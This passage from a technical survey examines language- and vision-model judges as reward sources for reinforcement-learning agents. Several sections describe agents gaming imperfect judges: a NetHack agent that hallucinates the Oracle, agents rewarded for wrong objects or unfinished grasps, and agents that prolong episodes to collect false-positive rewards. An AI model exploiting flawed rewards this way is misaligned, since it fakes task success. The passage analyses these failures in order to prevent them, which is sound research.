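The differences were much larger on real robots. There, the judge scored 60 of the robot's own attempts at each task, and the robot learned to imitate the better ones.

| Task | Before | Frozen judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
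| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The frozen judge was slightly better for the tissue task but made the robot worse at two others. Fine-tuning mainly made the judge more dependable. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that robots learned more when the judge's training included reinforcement learning on the accuracy of its scores, because ordinary fine-tuning mostly rewards fluent explanations.

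A frozen judge can train a robot very well. Memmel and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge a robot that had to put fruit in a bowl but kept picking up an ice cream cone. Its success rate rose from 10 to 100 per cent in about 90 minutes. A smaller frozen model, which used the probability of the word "True" as the reward, also gave high rewards for the cone, so the success rate was only 5 per cent. Fine-tuned judges can also reward the wrong object. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave full marks for moving it, and the robot's success rate reached 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent when Robometer was the judge.

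Many of these robots use large policies that process language and can already do part of the task. They receive the reward as a number, just as a small network would, but a less capable agent may produce far more behaviour unfamiliar to the judge. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained agents from camera images to fit a nut onto a peg in simulation. Their frozen judge, Qwen3-VL, often reported success while the robot was still lifting the nut. The reward rose during training, but the agents never completed the task.

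### Example videos in the prompt

Users can give a visual judge examples, just as Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of negotiations. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) reports that frozen models can use example videos to estimate progress on new tasks. Its method shuffles the frames of the video being judged, so the model cannot simply raise its score with time.

Examples of failure may be especially useful, because most robot datasets contain mainly successes. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 written descriptions of common failures, and in another version added videos of them. They report that adding the videos brought GPT-5's rankings closer to people's and reduced false positives. A phrase such as "leaves the object unstable" doesn't show the judge what instability looks like on a particular robot.

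Example videos make every call to the judge longer, which adds up over thousands of episodes. Gumbsch and colleagues instead use three to ten demonstrations to improve the judge's written instruction before training. A second model receives a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one only if the judge does better on the demonstrations. After 100 rounds, the instruction is fixed, and the agent trains without example videos in the judge's prompt. In simulated tasks, agents trained this way consistently did better than those trained with other zero-shot and few-shot visual judges.

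## Verdicts, scores and comparisons as rewards

Kwon and colleagues' parser turns every answer into 0 or 1, but a designer can instead use the probability that the frozen judge gives to "yes", ask it for a rating, or ask it which of two behaviours is better. The choice affects how much the agent can learn from each call and which of the judge's mistakes affect its reward.

### Four ways to use the judge's answer

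$p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "yes" and "no" given a description of a behaviour $x$, and $k$ is a rating from 0 to $K$.

| Judge's answer | Reward $\hat{r}(x)$ | Most information per call |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" | 1 bit |
| Probability | $p_{\text{yes}} / (p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}})$ | More than 1 bit if the probability varies finely |
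| Rating | $k/K$ | $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 for a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Comparison with $x'$ | None until a second model turns many comparisons into scores | 1 bit, or about 1.6 if ties are possible |

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If only 5 per cent of behaviours get a "yes", a verdict carries 0.29 bits on average. The figures in the table are upper limits, and a noisy rating can easily give the agent less information than a reliable verdict.

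The main weakness of verdicts is that they produce ties. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a yes-or-no reward is the same for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*). Ties are most harmful at the start of training, when every negotiation may earn a "no" and leave Alice nothing to learn from.

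The probability that the model assigns to "yes" can separate negotiations that receive the same verdict. A negotiation with a 0.30 probability of "yes" is a better starting point than one with 0.02, although the verdict on both is "no". But language models are often overconfident, and when a judge reasons at length, its reasoning usually determines the answer before the final word. The probabilities then sit close to 0 or 1 and add little information to the verdict. If a provider doesn't expose probabilities, the designer can ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and use the share of "yes" answers.

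Ratings also break ties, which helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the judge rates one behaviour at a time without a fixed reference, so a 6 in one call may mean the same as an 8 in another. Ratings can also cluster at one end of the scale.

Comparisons don't require a scale, and people often find it easier to choose between two things than to grade either. However, one behaviour wins the comparison even when both are bad. For example, if two negotiators give in immediately, the judge can still name one as more stubborn.

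### How comparisons become scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a positive strength $w$, and that the odds of the judge choosing $a$ over $b$ are $w_a$ to $w_b$. The probability of choosing $a$ is then $w_a/(w_a + w_b)$. Writing each strength as $w = e^{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the behaviour's score, gives

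$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\sigma_a}}{e^{\sigma_a} + e^{\sigma_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma_a - \sigma_b)}}.$$

Suppose the judge chooses $a$ over $b$ three times out of four, and $b$ over $c$ twice out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the scores of $a$ and $b$ differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and those of $b$ and $c$ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 for $a$ over $c$, or a probability of 86 per cent, without any comparison between them. This prediction assumes that all behaviours lie on a single line from worse to better. A judge that chose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ would violate that assumption.

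In practice, $\sigma$ is the output of a small neural network that reads a description, an image or the state itself. Training adjusts its weights $\psi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log P_\psi(a \succ b) + (1-y)\log P_\psi(b \succ a)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge chose $a$ and 0 if it chose $b$. Some systems set $y$ to one half for a tie, and others discard the pair. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. If the network gave $a$ a probability of 0.5 and the judge chose $a$, the push is five times as strong as if the network had given it 0.9.

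After training, the network can score behaviours that the judge never compared. It can therefore quickly compute a reward for the agent at every step, while the slow language model labels only a sample of behaviours.

The scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. But if the agent collects a score at each step, adding 5 gives a 100-step episode 500 more points and a ten-step episode 50 more, so the agent may learn to prolong its episodes. Designers have to correct for this separately, for instance by shifting the scores to an average of zero or subtracting a penalty at every step.

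### Motif and the move away from direct judgement

A game of NetHack lasts many thousands of steps, far too many for a call at each one. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, avoided this by separating the judge from the agent's training:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." The messages came from games played by an earlier agent.
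2. A small network learned scores from these comparisons.
3. A new agent trained on the scores, without calling the language model.

The researchers had to process the scores before the agent could use them. A message $m$ with a score in the lower half of the range earned nothing, and any other earned

$$r(m) = \frac{\sigma(m)}{N(m)^3},$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often it has appeared in the current game. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Without the counts, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that their available actions did not let them use. The cut-off removes noise but also removes penalties, so messages about harming the agent's pet, which are among the lowest-scoring, cost it nothing.

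Agents trained only on these rewards achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the game score, and combining the two worked better still. In tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded, while Klissarov and colleagues' agents often did. Replacing a neutral prompt with one that favoured combat led agents to kill 150 per cent more monsters, and replacing it with one that favoured gold led them to collect 106 per cent more gold.

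The combined reward also produced the agent described earlier that hallucinated the Oracle and "succeeded" in about 30 per cent of games. When the prompt was reworded with almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A small change in the judge's comparisons can evidently lead to a completely different strategy.

The language model in this system is still frozen, but the scoring network is now the reward function. The scoring network can misjudge a message that the language model would have judged correctly, but it can also average out some of the language model's errors. Adapting to a new user requires new labels and a new scoring network, whereas a language model that judges directly needs only new examples in its prompt. The prompt in *Motif* also described good play without giving any judged examples, so the method uses a language model as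 a judge but is not few-shot.

### Verdicts against comparisons in ONI

Collecting the messages for *Motif* took an extra billion steps of play by an agent that was already rewarded with the game score. Zheng and colleagues avoided this step with ONI, which labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent trains. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, runs on a separate machine so that the agent never waits for it. It labelled about 810,000 messages during a run of 2 billion steps, or one for every 2,500 steps. The run took about 20 hours, and judging every step at the same rate would have taken more than five years.

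Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels:

- Retrieval stores the judge's verdict on each message in a table. Messages without a verdict earn 0.
- Classification trains a small network to predict the verdict, and pays 1 if the predicted probability of a positive verdict is above one half.
- Ranking trains a scoring network on comparisons, as in *Motif*.

Retrieval is close to the original method because the agent trains on the judge's own verdicts, just as the Ultimatum Game agent trained on saved answers. The prompt for retrieval and classification was also few-shot, with four explained examples. The researchers reversed the aim "kill monsters but don't collect gold" by changing the description and the examples' labels, and the agents' behaviour changed to match.

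Classification did as well as *Motif* on every task except the Oracle, and slightly but consistently better than retrieval. Ranking did not do significantly better than classification, despite its finer scale. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, because they take place early in the game, where the same few messages keep appearing.

The advantage of a trained network became clear with only 1 per cent of the labels, when retrieval did much worse but classification held up. Ranking's performance depended heavily on which messages the judge compared. Ranking failed when every distinct message was equally likely to be chosen, probably because the judge then rarely compared the most common ones, such as the blank message that appears for much of the game.

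Using the classifier's probability as the reward, instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, made little difference. The probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 during training, which the researchers attribute to the judge labelling each message only once. The classifier therefore never learned which messages the judge would have labelled differently on repeated attempts.

### Ratings against comparisons in RL-VLM-F

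*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways for a model to judge images, comparing them in pairs and rating them one at a time. The seven simulated tasks included balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. For comparisons, a vision-language model, usually Gemini-Pro, received a one-sentence goal and two images from the agent's recent experience. It described how well each image met the goal, then chose the better one or reported no difference. A scoring network learned from these choices, and its scores served as the agent's reward. The agent itself observed only numbers from the simulator, not text or images. For ratings, the same vision-language model scored single images from 0 to 1, and a network learned to predict those scores.

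Comparisons led to better agents on all seven tasks. On every task except folding cloth, these agents did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons computed from the simulator's own reward. In the drawer task, the rating network's output stayed at 0, even on a recording of an expert opening the drawer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model probably rated most images 0 during training, so the network could keep its error low by always predicting 0. Comparing two images could still show in which one the drawer was slightly further open.

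The judge's choices became more accurate as the difference in progress between the two images grew. Near the end of training, an agent mostly behaves in similar ways, so random pairs from its latest experience become harder to judge just when the remaining differences matter most. Keeping older images in the pool provides easier pairs, but these provide less information about the final details.

This experiment used models from 2023. Memmel and colleagues have since successfully trained a robot on Gemini's ratings, which suggests that ratings have improved. Comparisons therefore probably have a smaller advantage over ratings with a current judge, but the seven tasks would have to be rerun to find out how much smaller.

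*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that skips the scoring network and trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences. This removes one source of error, but it leaves no reward function that a designer could inspect or use to train another agent.

### Repeated rankings and score differences

The processing in *Motif* has several settings that a designer must tune. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid most of this processing in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* by using a reward that shrinks when the judge's verdict is uncertain. The judge receives descriptions of two successive states, such as a pole leaning to the right and then standing almost upright, and classifies the change as good or not. The prompt includes a worked example, so this judge is also few-shot.

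The same question may get different answers when the designer repeats it. Let $c$ be the share of answers that rank state $a$ above state $b$, which Lin and colleagues treat as the judge's confidence. The loss for the pair is

$$\ell = -c \ln P - (1-c)\ln(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing $a$. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives $P = c$, and therefore

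$$\sigma_a - \sigma_b = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The reward for a step is the difference between the new state's score and the old one's:

$$r(s_t) = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}).$$

The next table shows the reward an agent would receive for moving from $b$ to $a$ after the designer has asked about the pair ten times.

| Answers that rank $a$ above $b$ | Reward for moving from $b$ to $a$ |
|---|---|
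| 5 of 10 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| 10 of 10 | Grows until training stops |

With five answers on each side, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the scores are equal and 0.81 if they differ by 1, so training brings the scores closer together and the reward goes to zero. The formula is exact only for an isolated pair, because in a real task each state appears in many pairs and its score has to fit all of them.

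Using differences also removes the incentive to linger. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor whose squares score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the episode ends at the last one. If the agent received the scores directly, waiting ten steps on the square that scores 3 would earn 30, while finishing would earn 4. With differences, waiting earns nothing and finishing earns 1.

### When the rankings were good enough

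Lin and colleagues tested four judges in three grid worlds, where the agent had to pass through zero, one or two locked doors to reach a goal. In the table, the number before the arrow is the share of 1,000 pairs that the judge ranked correctly, and the number after it is the share ranked correctly by the scoring network trained on the judge's answers.

| Judge | No doors | One door | Two doors |
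|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Mixtral | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The scoring network was at least as accurate as the judge in every case, probably because training on rankings of similar states corrected isolated mistakes. It improved little on Llama-3 8B in the one-door task, where the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

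With the two stronger judges, the difference reward trained agents faster and to a higher final return than the direct score did. In the tasks with doors, it matched or beat the standard hand-written reward. With the two weaker judges, neither reward trained a successful agent in those tasks when the judge ranked each pair once. The lowest network accuracy that worked in those tasks was 0.96 and the highest that failed was 0.74, so the required accuracy could lie anywhere between the two.

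Ranking each pair several times helped. In a simulation of the two-door task with artificial errors, agents became nearly optimal with rankings that were only 60 per cent accurate when each pair was ranked ten times. If the errors are independent, the majority of ten answers is right for 63 per cent of pairs and wrong for 17 per cent, with a tie for the other 20 per cent. A single answer would be wrong for 40 per cent. Real models' errors are less independent, because a model that misunderstands locked doors will probably make the same mistake each time. Repetition still improved training in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it with Mixtral, using five answers per pair, and it helped most in the one-door task.

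The results were less clear on three simulated robot tasks. The difference reward was usually slightly better than the direct score or about equal, but the direct score did better with the weaker judges. Lin and colleagues blame the prompt used for the hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. The prompt asked the judges to compare speeds, and the weaker ones rewarded going faster rather than going forward. This explains why the agents did badly, but not why they did less badly with the direct score.

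### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Lin and colleagues call their score a potential, a term from a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The theorem concerns bonuses that a designer adds to a true reward to speed up learning. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

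Adding $F$ to the true reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. For any bonus without this form, there is some environment and true reward for which the best policy with the bonus is not the best under the true reward alone.

The first part follows from adding up the discounted bonuses in an episode of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel:

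$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change where it started, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

The guarantee holds only if the potential depends only on the state and stays the same during training, $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor, and states that end an episode have a potential of zero. Even then, the theorem does not guarantee faster learning. A misleading potential can steer the agent toward worse actions for most of its training, even though it does not change which policy is best. A bonus of this form also cannot fix a faulty true reward. In the Oracle task, the game itself rewarded the agent for hallucinating, so the bonus would have left that strategy just as rewarding.

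When the judge supplies the only reward, the guarantee is no help. With no true reward, every policy is equally good, and by the theorem, adding the bonus leaves them all equally good. In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight to the end collects bonuses that sum to zero, and so does one that first wastes two steps.

Lin and colleagues' agents could learn because their reward leaves out $\gamma$ and the final state keeps its score. In the corridor, walking straight to the end then gives a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \approx 3.44$, while first wasting two steps lowers the return to 2.79. The best policy is roughly the one that reaches high-scoring states soonest. That is the right policy if the goal has the highest score, but if the network scores another state higher, the agent will go there instead.

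Without discounting, the differences add up to the last score minus the first, however long the agent takes. The reward therefore needs some way to discourage delay. In most experiments, the researchers subtracted a constant at every step, as they did for the direct score. In the one-door task, training with the difference reward worked for a wider range of penalties, and a standard discount factor of 0.99 could replace the penalty.

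### Training on the judge's preferences alone

The agents in *Motif* and ONI made progress in NetHack using only the judge's reward. Evidence from robots is more mixed. In Jian, Wei and colleagues' *LAPP* (2025), a language model compares records of a robot's states and actions. A network learns to predict the model's preferences while the robot trains, and its predictions guide the policy. Jian and colleagues report that a four-legged robot learned backflips, which it had not managed with hand-written rewards or ordinary language-model rewards.

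*ROOT* later tests the method without the environment's hand-written reward, leaving only the preferences. The table shows how closely the robots' movements matched the requested ones, alongside the best result from five other methods that all use language models to write or configure reward functions.

| Movement | *LAPP*, preferences only | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.0% | 86.8% |
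| Pace | 7.5% | 78.4% |
| Canter | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Spider-like creep | 54.4% | 35.5% |
| Crab-like crawl | 31.2% | 65.2% |

Preferences alone were enough for the canter and the creep but not for the trot or the pace. The measure for the trot and the pace multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a robot that fails completely on one of these scores zero. Those two movements also ran in a different simulator from the other three, which may have contributed. The test suggests that in some tasks much of the original method's success came from the hand-written environment reward. It does not show that the method fails, since it was designed to be used with such a reward.

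Two later papers also study learning from a language model's preferences. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses pairs that are too ambiguous to compare, and *MAPL* (2026) applies preference learning with several objectives to walking robots.

### Matching the reward to the task

A direct verdict at the end of each episode is the simplest reward for a short task with a clear standard. A run of a few hundred negotiations needs only a few hundred calls to the language model, and no scoring network adds its own errors. If almost every early episode gets a "no", rewarding the agent with the probability of "yes" or a rating instead gives it something to improve.

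Long tasks usually need a second model because the judge is too slow to evaluate every step the agent takes. When the same kinds of events keep recurring, the ONI results support using a classifier trained on verdicts, since comparisons were harder to set up and brought no clear benefit. When progress is gradual, as in opening a drawer, comparisons capture small improvements that verdicts miss. In such tasks, rewarding the agent for the change in score from one step to the next keeps it from lingering in a good state, as long as the judge can tell whether a single step was an improvement.

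Comparisons suit vague objectives best. A user who can't say whether a negotiation deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 for flexibility may still know which of two negotiations was more flexible, and can put a few such choices in the judge's prompt. Comparing whole episodes also avoids having to decide whether a single move was flexible. But comparisons only rank behaviours against one another, so the designer still needs a few verdicts, preferably from the user, to find out whether the highest-ranked behaviour is good enough.

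## Errors that act like noise

A judge that is sometimes wrong can still train a good agent if its mistakes are equally likely on all behaviours of the same quality. In the simplest model of such a judge, the chance of a "yes" depends only on whether the behaviour meets the objective. Two numbers then describe the judge completely. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful behaviours that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failing behaviours that it accepts.

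### The expected verdict

Let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a behaviour that meets the objective and 0 for any other. The average verdict is TPR when $r^* = 1$ and FPR when $r^* = 0$, so both cases fit the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{r} \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,r^*.$$

If a policy succeeds in a share $p$ of its episodes and the judge gives one verdict per episode, the average proxy reward is $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$. Only the second term varies between policies, and it rises with $p$ whenever TPR exceeds FPR, so the policy that succeeds most often also earns the most proxy reward. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success, and if FPR is higher, training favours failure.

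Statisticians call the difference $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ Youden's index. It can distinguish between judges with the same labelling accuracy. Two of the hypothetical judges of versatility described earlier were right 70 per cent of the time, but $J$ is 0 for the one that always answered "no" and $0.80 - 0.34 = 0.46$ for the one that accepted 24 negotiations of each kind.

Suppose 30 per cent of Alice's negotiations are stubborn, as the user wants, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The average reward is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.34$. Alice's learning algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, so a stubborn negotiation receives a credit of 0.56 on average and any other receives −0.24. With a perfect judge, the credits would be 0.7 and −0.3. The errors multiply both credits by $J = 0.8$, so the updates still point in the right direction but are weaker.

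This result holds only if the verdict is the agent's entire reward. A designer might also subtract 0.01 per step to discourage delay. If success takes 85 steps, it earns 0.15 under the true reward, while giving up after one step loses 0.01. With the imperfect judge, success earns $0.9 - 0.85 = 0.05$ on average and giving up earns $0.1 - 0.01 = 0.09$, so giving up becomes the best policy. Discounting can have a similar effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success after 300 steps is worth about 0.04, less than the 0.1 that an immediate failure earns on average.

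Language-model training usually includes such a term, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a fixed penalty, random errors reduce both the speed of learning and the accuracy at which training settles. Agents trained from scratch rarely have that penalty, but step costs and added simulator rewards, like those in the highway study, also gain influence when the judge's signal shrinks.

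### How much slower the agent learns

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the role of $J$ by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs. They ran tests on each program and flipped some of the results at random. The model solved about 13 per cent of the validation problems before training.

| TPR | FPR | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
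| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ determined whether the model improved, as the formula predicts. The formula does not involve language, so this should hold for Alice too, although the percentages will differ. Rad and colleagues also argue that errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Their mathematical model implies this when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

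In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) derived an upper limit on the delay for a version of Q-learning, the algorithm on which DQN builds. If the designer corrects the rewards for the known error rates, the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to $1/J^2$, which is 1.6 for $J = 0.8$, 4 for $J = 0.5$ and 100 for $J = 0.1$. $J$ is squared because halving the signal means that four times as many samples must be averaged to overcome the noise.

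Some training runs fail well before $J$ reaches zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. In one of these studies, a model scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the training questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, although $J$ was still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of learning, but whether a network stays stable under noisy updates also depends on the network itself and the training settings.

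### False positives when success is rare

Two judges with the same $J$ can differ greatly in how much an agent learns from them. Take an agent that succeeds in 2 per cent of its episodes, which is common early in training on a difficult task. The table shows how three judges would label 1,000 of its episodes, 20 of them successful.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Episodes needed to detect an improvement |
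|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1,900 |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.0 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 2,400 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 13,200 |

Precision is the share of accepted behaviours that meet the objective. The lenient judge accepts more of the successes, but failures are 49 times as common as successes, so even a low false-positive rate makes most of its acceptances wrong.

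The last column measures what this costs. It gives the number of episodes needed from each of two policies to tell one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of their episodes, the average verdicts differ by $0.01J$. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each policy must complete

$$n = \frac{4\,[\,q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\,]}{(0.01J)^2}$$

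episodes. The strict and lenient judges have the same denominator, but the lenient judge's verdicts vary much more because of its false positives. An agent would therefore need more than five times as many episodes to learn the same thing from it.

The lenient judge's disadvantage shrinks as the agent improves. Its precision reaches 90 per cent once half of the episodes succeed. When 90 per cent of episodes succeed, its verdicts vary less than those of the strict judge, which still rejects a fifth of all successes, so the lenient judge becomes more useful. Designers can therefore expect false positives to do most of their damage early in training and false negatives late.

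The two rows with $J = 0.3$ in the experiment by Rad and colleagues fit this pattern. The model learned more from the judge that made only false negatives, although the gap was just 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues connect this result to a part of their theory in which errors eventually die out faster without false negatives, but that part concerns late training and favours the judge that made only false positives. Their equation for the whole of training explains the result better. It makes the update size proportional to $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. At the starting accuracy of 13 per cent, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the model initially learns more than twice as fast from the judge that makes only false negatives.

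A small network that starts with random weights often has a lower success rate than a pretrained language model, so false positives should, if anything, matter more for the agents usually trained with a frozen judge.

### A verdict at every step

The guarantee about the best policy no longer holds if the judge evaluates every step, because a longer episode then has more chances for a false positive. For example, an agent might be able to finish a task in ten steps, with the episode ending when it finishes or after 100 steps. At each step, the judge decides whether the task is complete, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05.

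An agent that leaves the task unfinished for all 100 steps earns an average reward of $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. An agent that finishes at step 10 earns an average of $9 \times 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.35$. Training therefore favours leaving the task unfinished, although $J$ is 0.85 and 95 per cent of the judge's verdicts on unfinished work are correct.

Finishing would yield more reward than not finishing only if the FPR were below $0.9/91$, or about 1 per cent. If episodes could last 1,000 steps, the FPR would have to be below about 0.09 per cent. Longer episodes require a lower FPR, and raising the TPR to 1 would hardly change these limits.

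Discounting makes finishing more rewarding than loitering only if it is strong. With $\gamma = 0.99$, loitering still earns 3.17 and finishing 1.25. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing earns 0.65 and loitering 0.50, but an agent that discounts so heavily also gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away.

Rewarding only the first "yes" removes most of the loitering agent's advantage. That agent can then receive at most 1, and its chance of at least one false positive in 100 steps is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 per cent. The agent that finishes at step 10 has a 93.7 per cent chance of being rewarded, because the judge may fail to detect the completed task. The rewards are almost equal, but the agent still has no reason to finish. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in their negotiation task by asking for one verdict at the end.

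Subtracting the FPR from every reward works better. Loitering then earns $100 \times (0.05 - 0.05) = 0$ on average, while finishing earns $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$. However, the designer has to know the FPR precisely. If the designer subtracts 0.04 when the true rate is 0.05, loitering still earns 1, while finishing earns 0.95.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Wang, Liu and Li turned this subtraction into a general correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is

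$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\hat{r} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a "yes" is worth 1.125 and a "no" is worth −0.125. A good behaviour then earns $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ on average, and a bad one earns $0.1 \times 1.125 - 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0$. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, and Wang, Liu and Li proved that Q-learning with it converges to the best policy. The correction raises the reward's variance, which grows without limit as $J$ approaches 0.

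The researchers tested the correction on agents that do not use language. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At their noise level of 0.7, DQN agents scored 17.2 with the uncorrected rewards. If 70 per cent of the rewards were −1, each step would earn −0.4 on average, so the agent would do best to drop the pole quickly. With the correction, the agents scored 185.8 when the researchers supplied the error rates and 189.3 when the program estimated them.

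Results on five Atari games varied more. At a noise level of 0.3, the correction with estimated rates raised the total score by 80.8 per cent, but about 70 per cent of that gain came from Carnival, and the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models and added a version that needs only the TPR. It gives a "yes" the weight $1 - \text{TPR}$ and a "no" the weight $-\text{TPR}$. Good behaviours then average zero and bad ones average $-J$, so the agent learns by avoiding bad behaviours. Because this version doesn't divide by $J$, it keeps the variance down when the judge is poor.

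Both corrections make little difference to an agent like Alice. Her algorithm subtracts the average reward, which removes any constant, and multiplying every reward by $1/J$ only changes the step size. The same happens in GRPO, a common method for language models that compares several answers to each question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their weights after the rescaling, so their corrected and uncorrected runs differ in more than the correction. The correction is most useful where the number of verdicts varies between episodes, as in CartPole, because subtracting a constant there changes what the agent should do.

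El Mansouri and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so dividing by $J$ strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With an existing reward model as the judge, this correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy in school mathematics from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. In a test with artificial errors, however, the same model scored 71.0 per cent after correction and only 65.7 per cent with perfect rewards. Removing noise cannot explain why the corrected rewards beat perfect ones, so part of the benefit probably comes from the reward's greater weight relative to the penalty.

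The corrections also assume that the error rates are the same for every behaviour. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption by giving some answer formats a false negative rate of 5 per cent and others 45 per cent, with an FPR of 20 per cent throughout. Uncorrected training reduced the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, even though $J$ was positive for both kinds of format. With the corrections, it reached about 31 or 32 per cent. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes and the TPR-only correction failed even with the true error rates.

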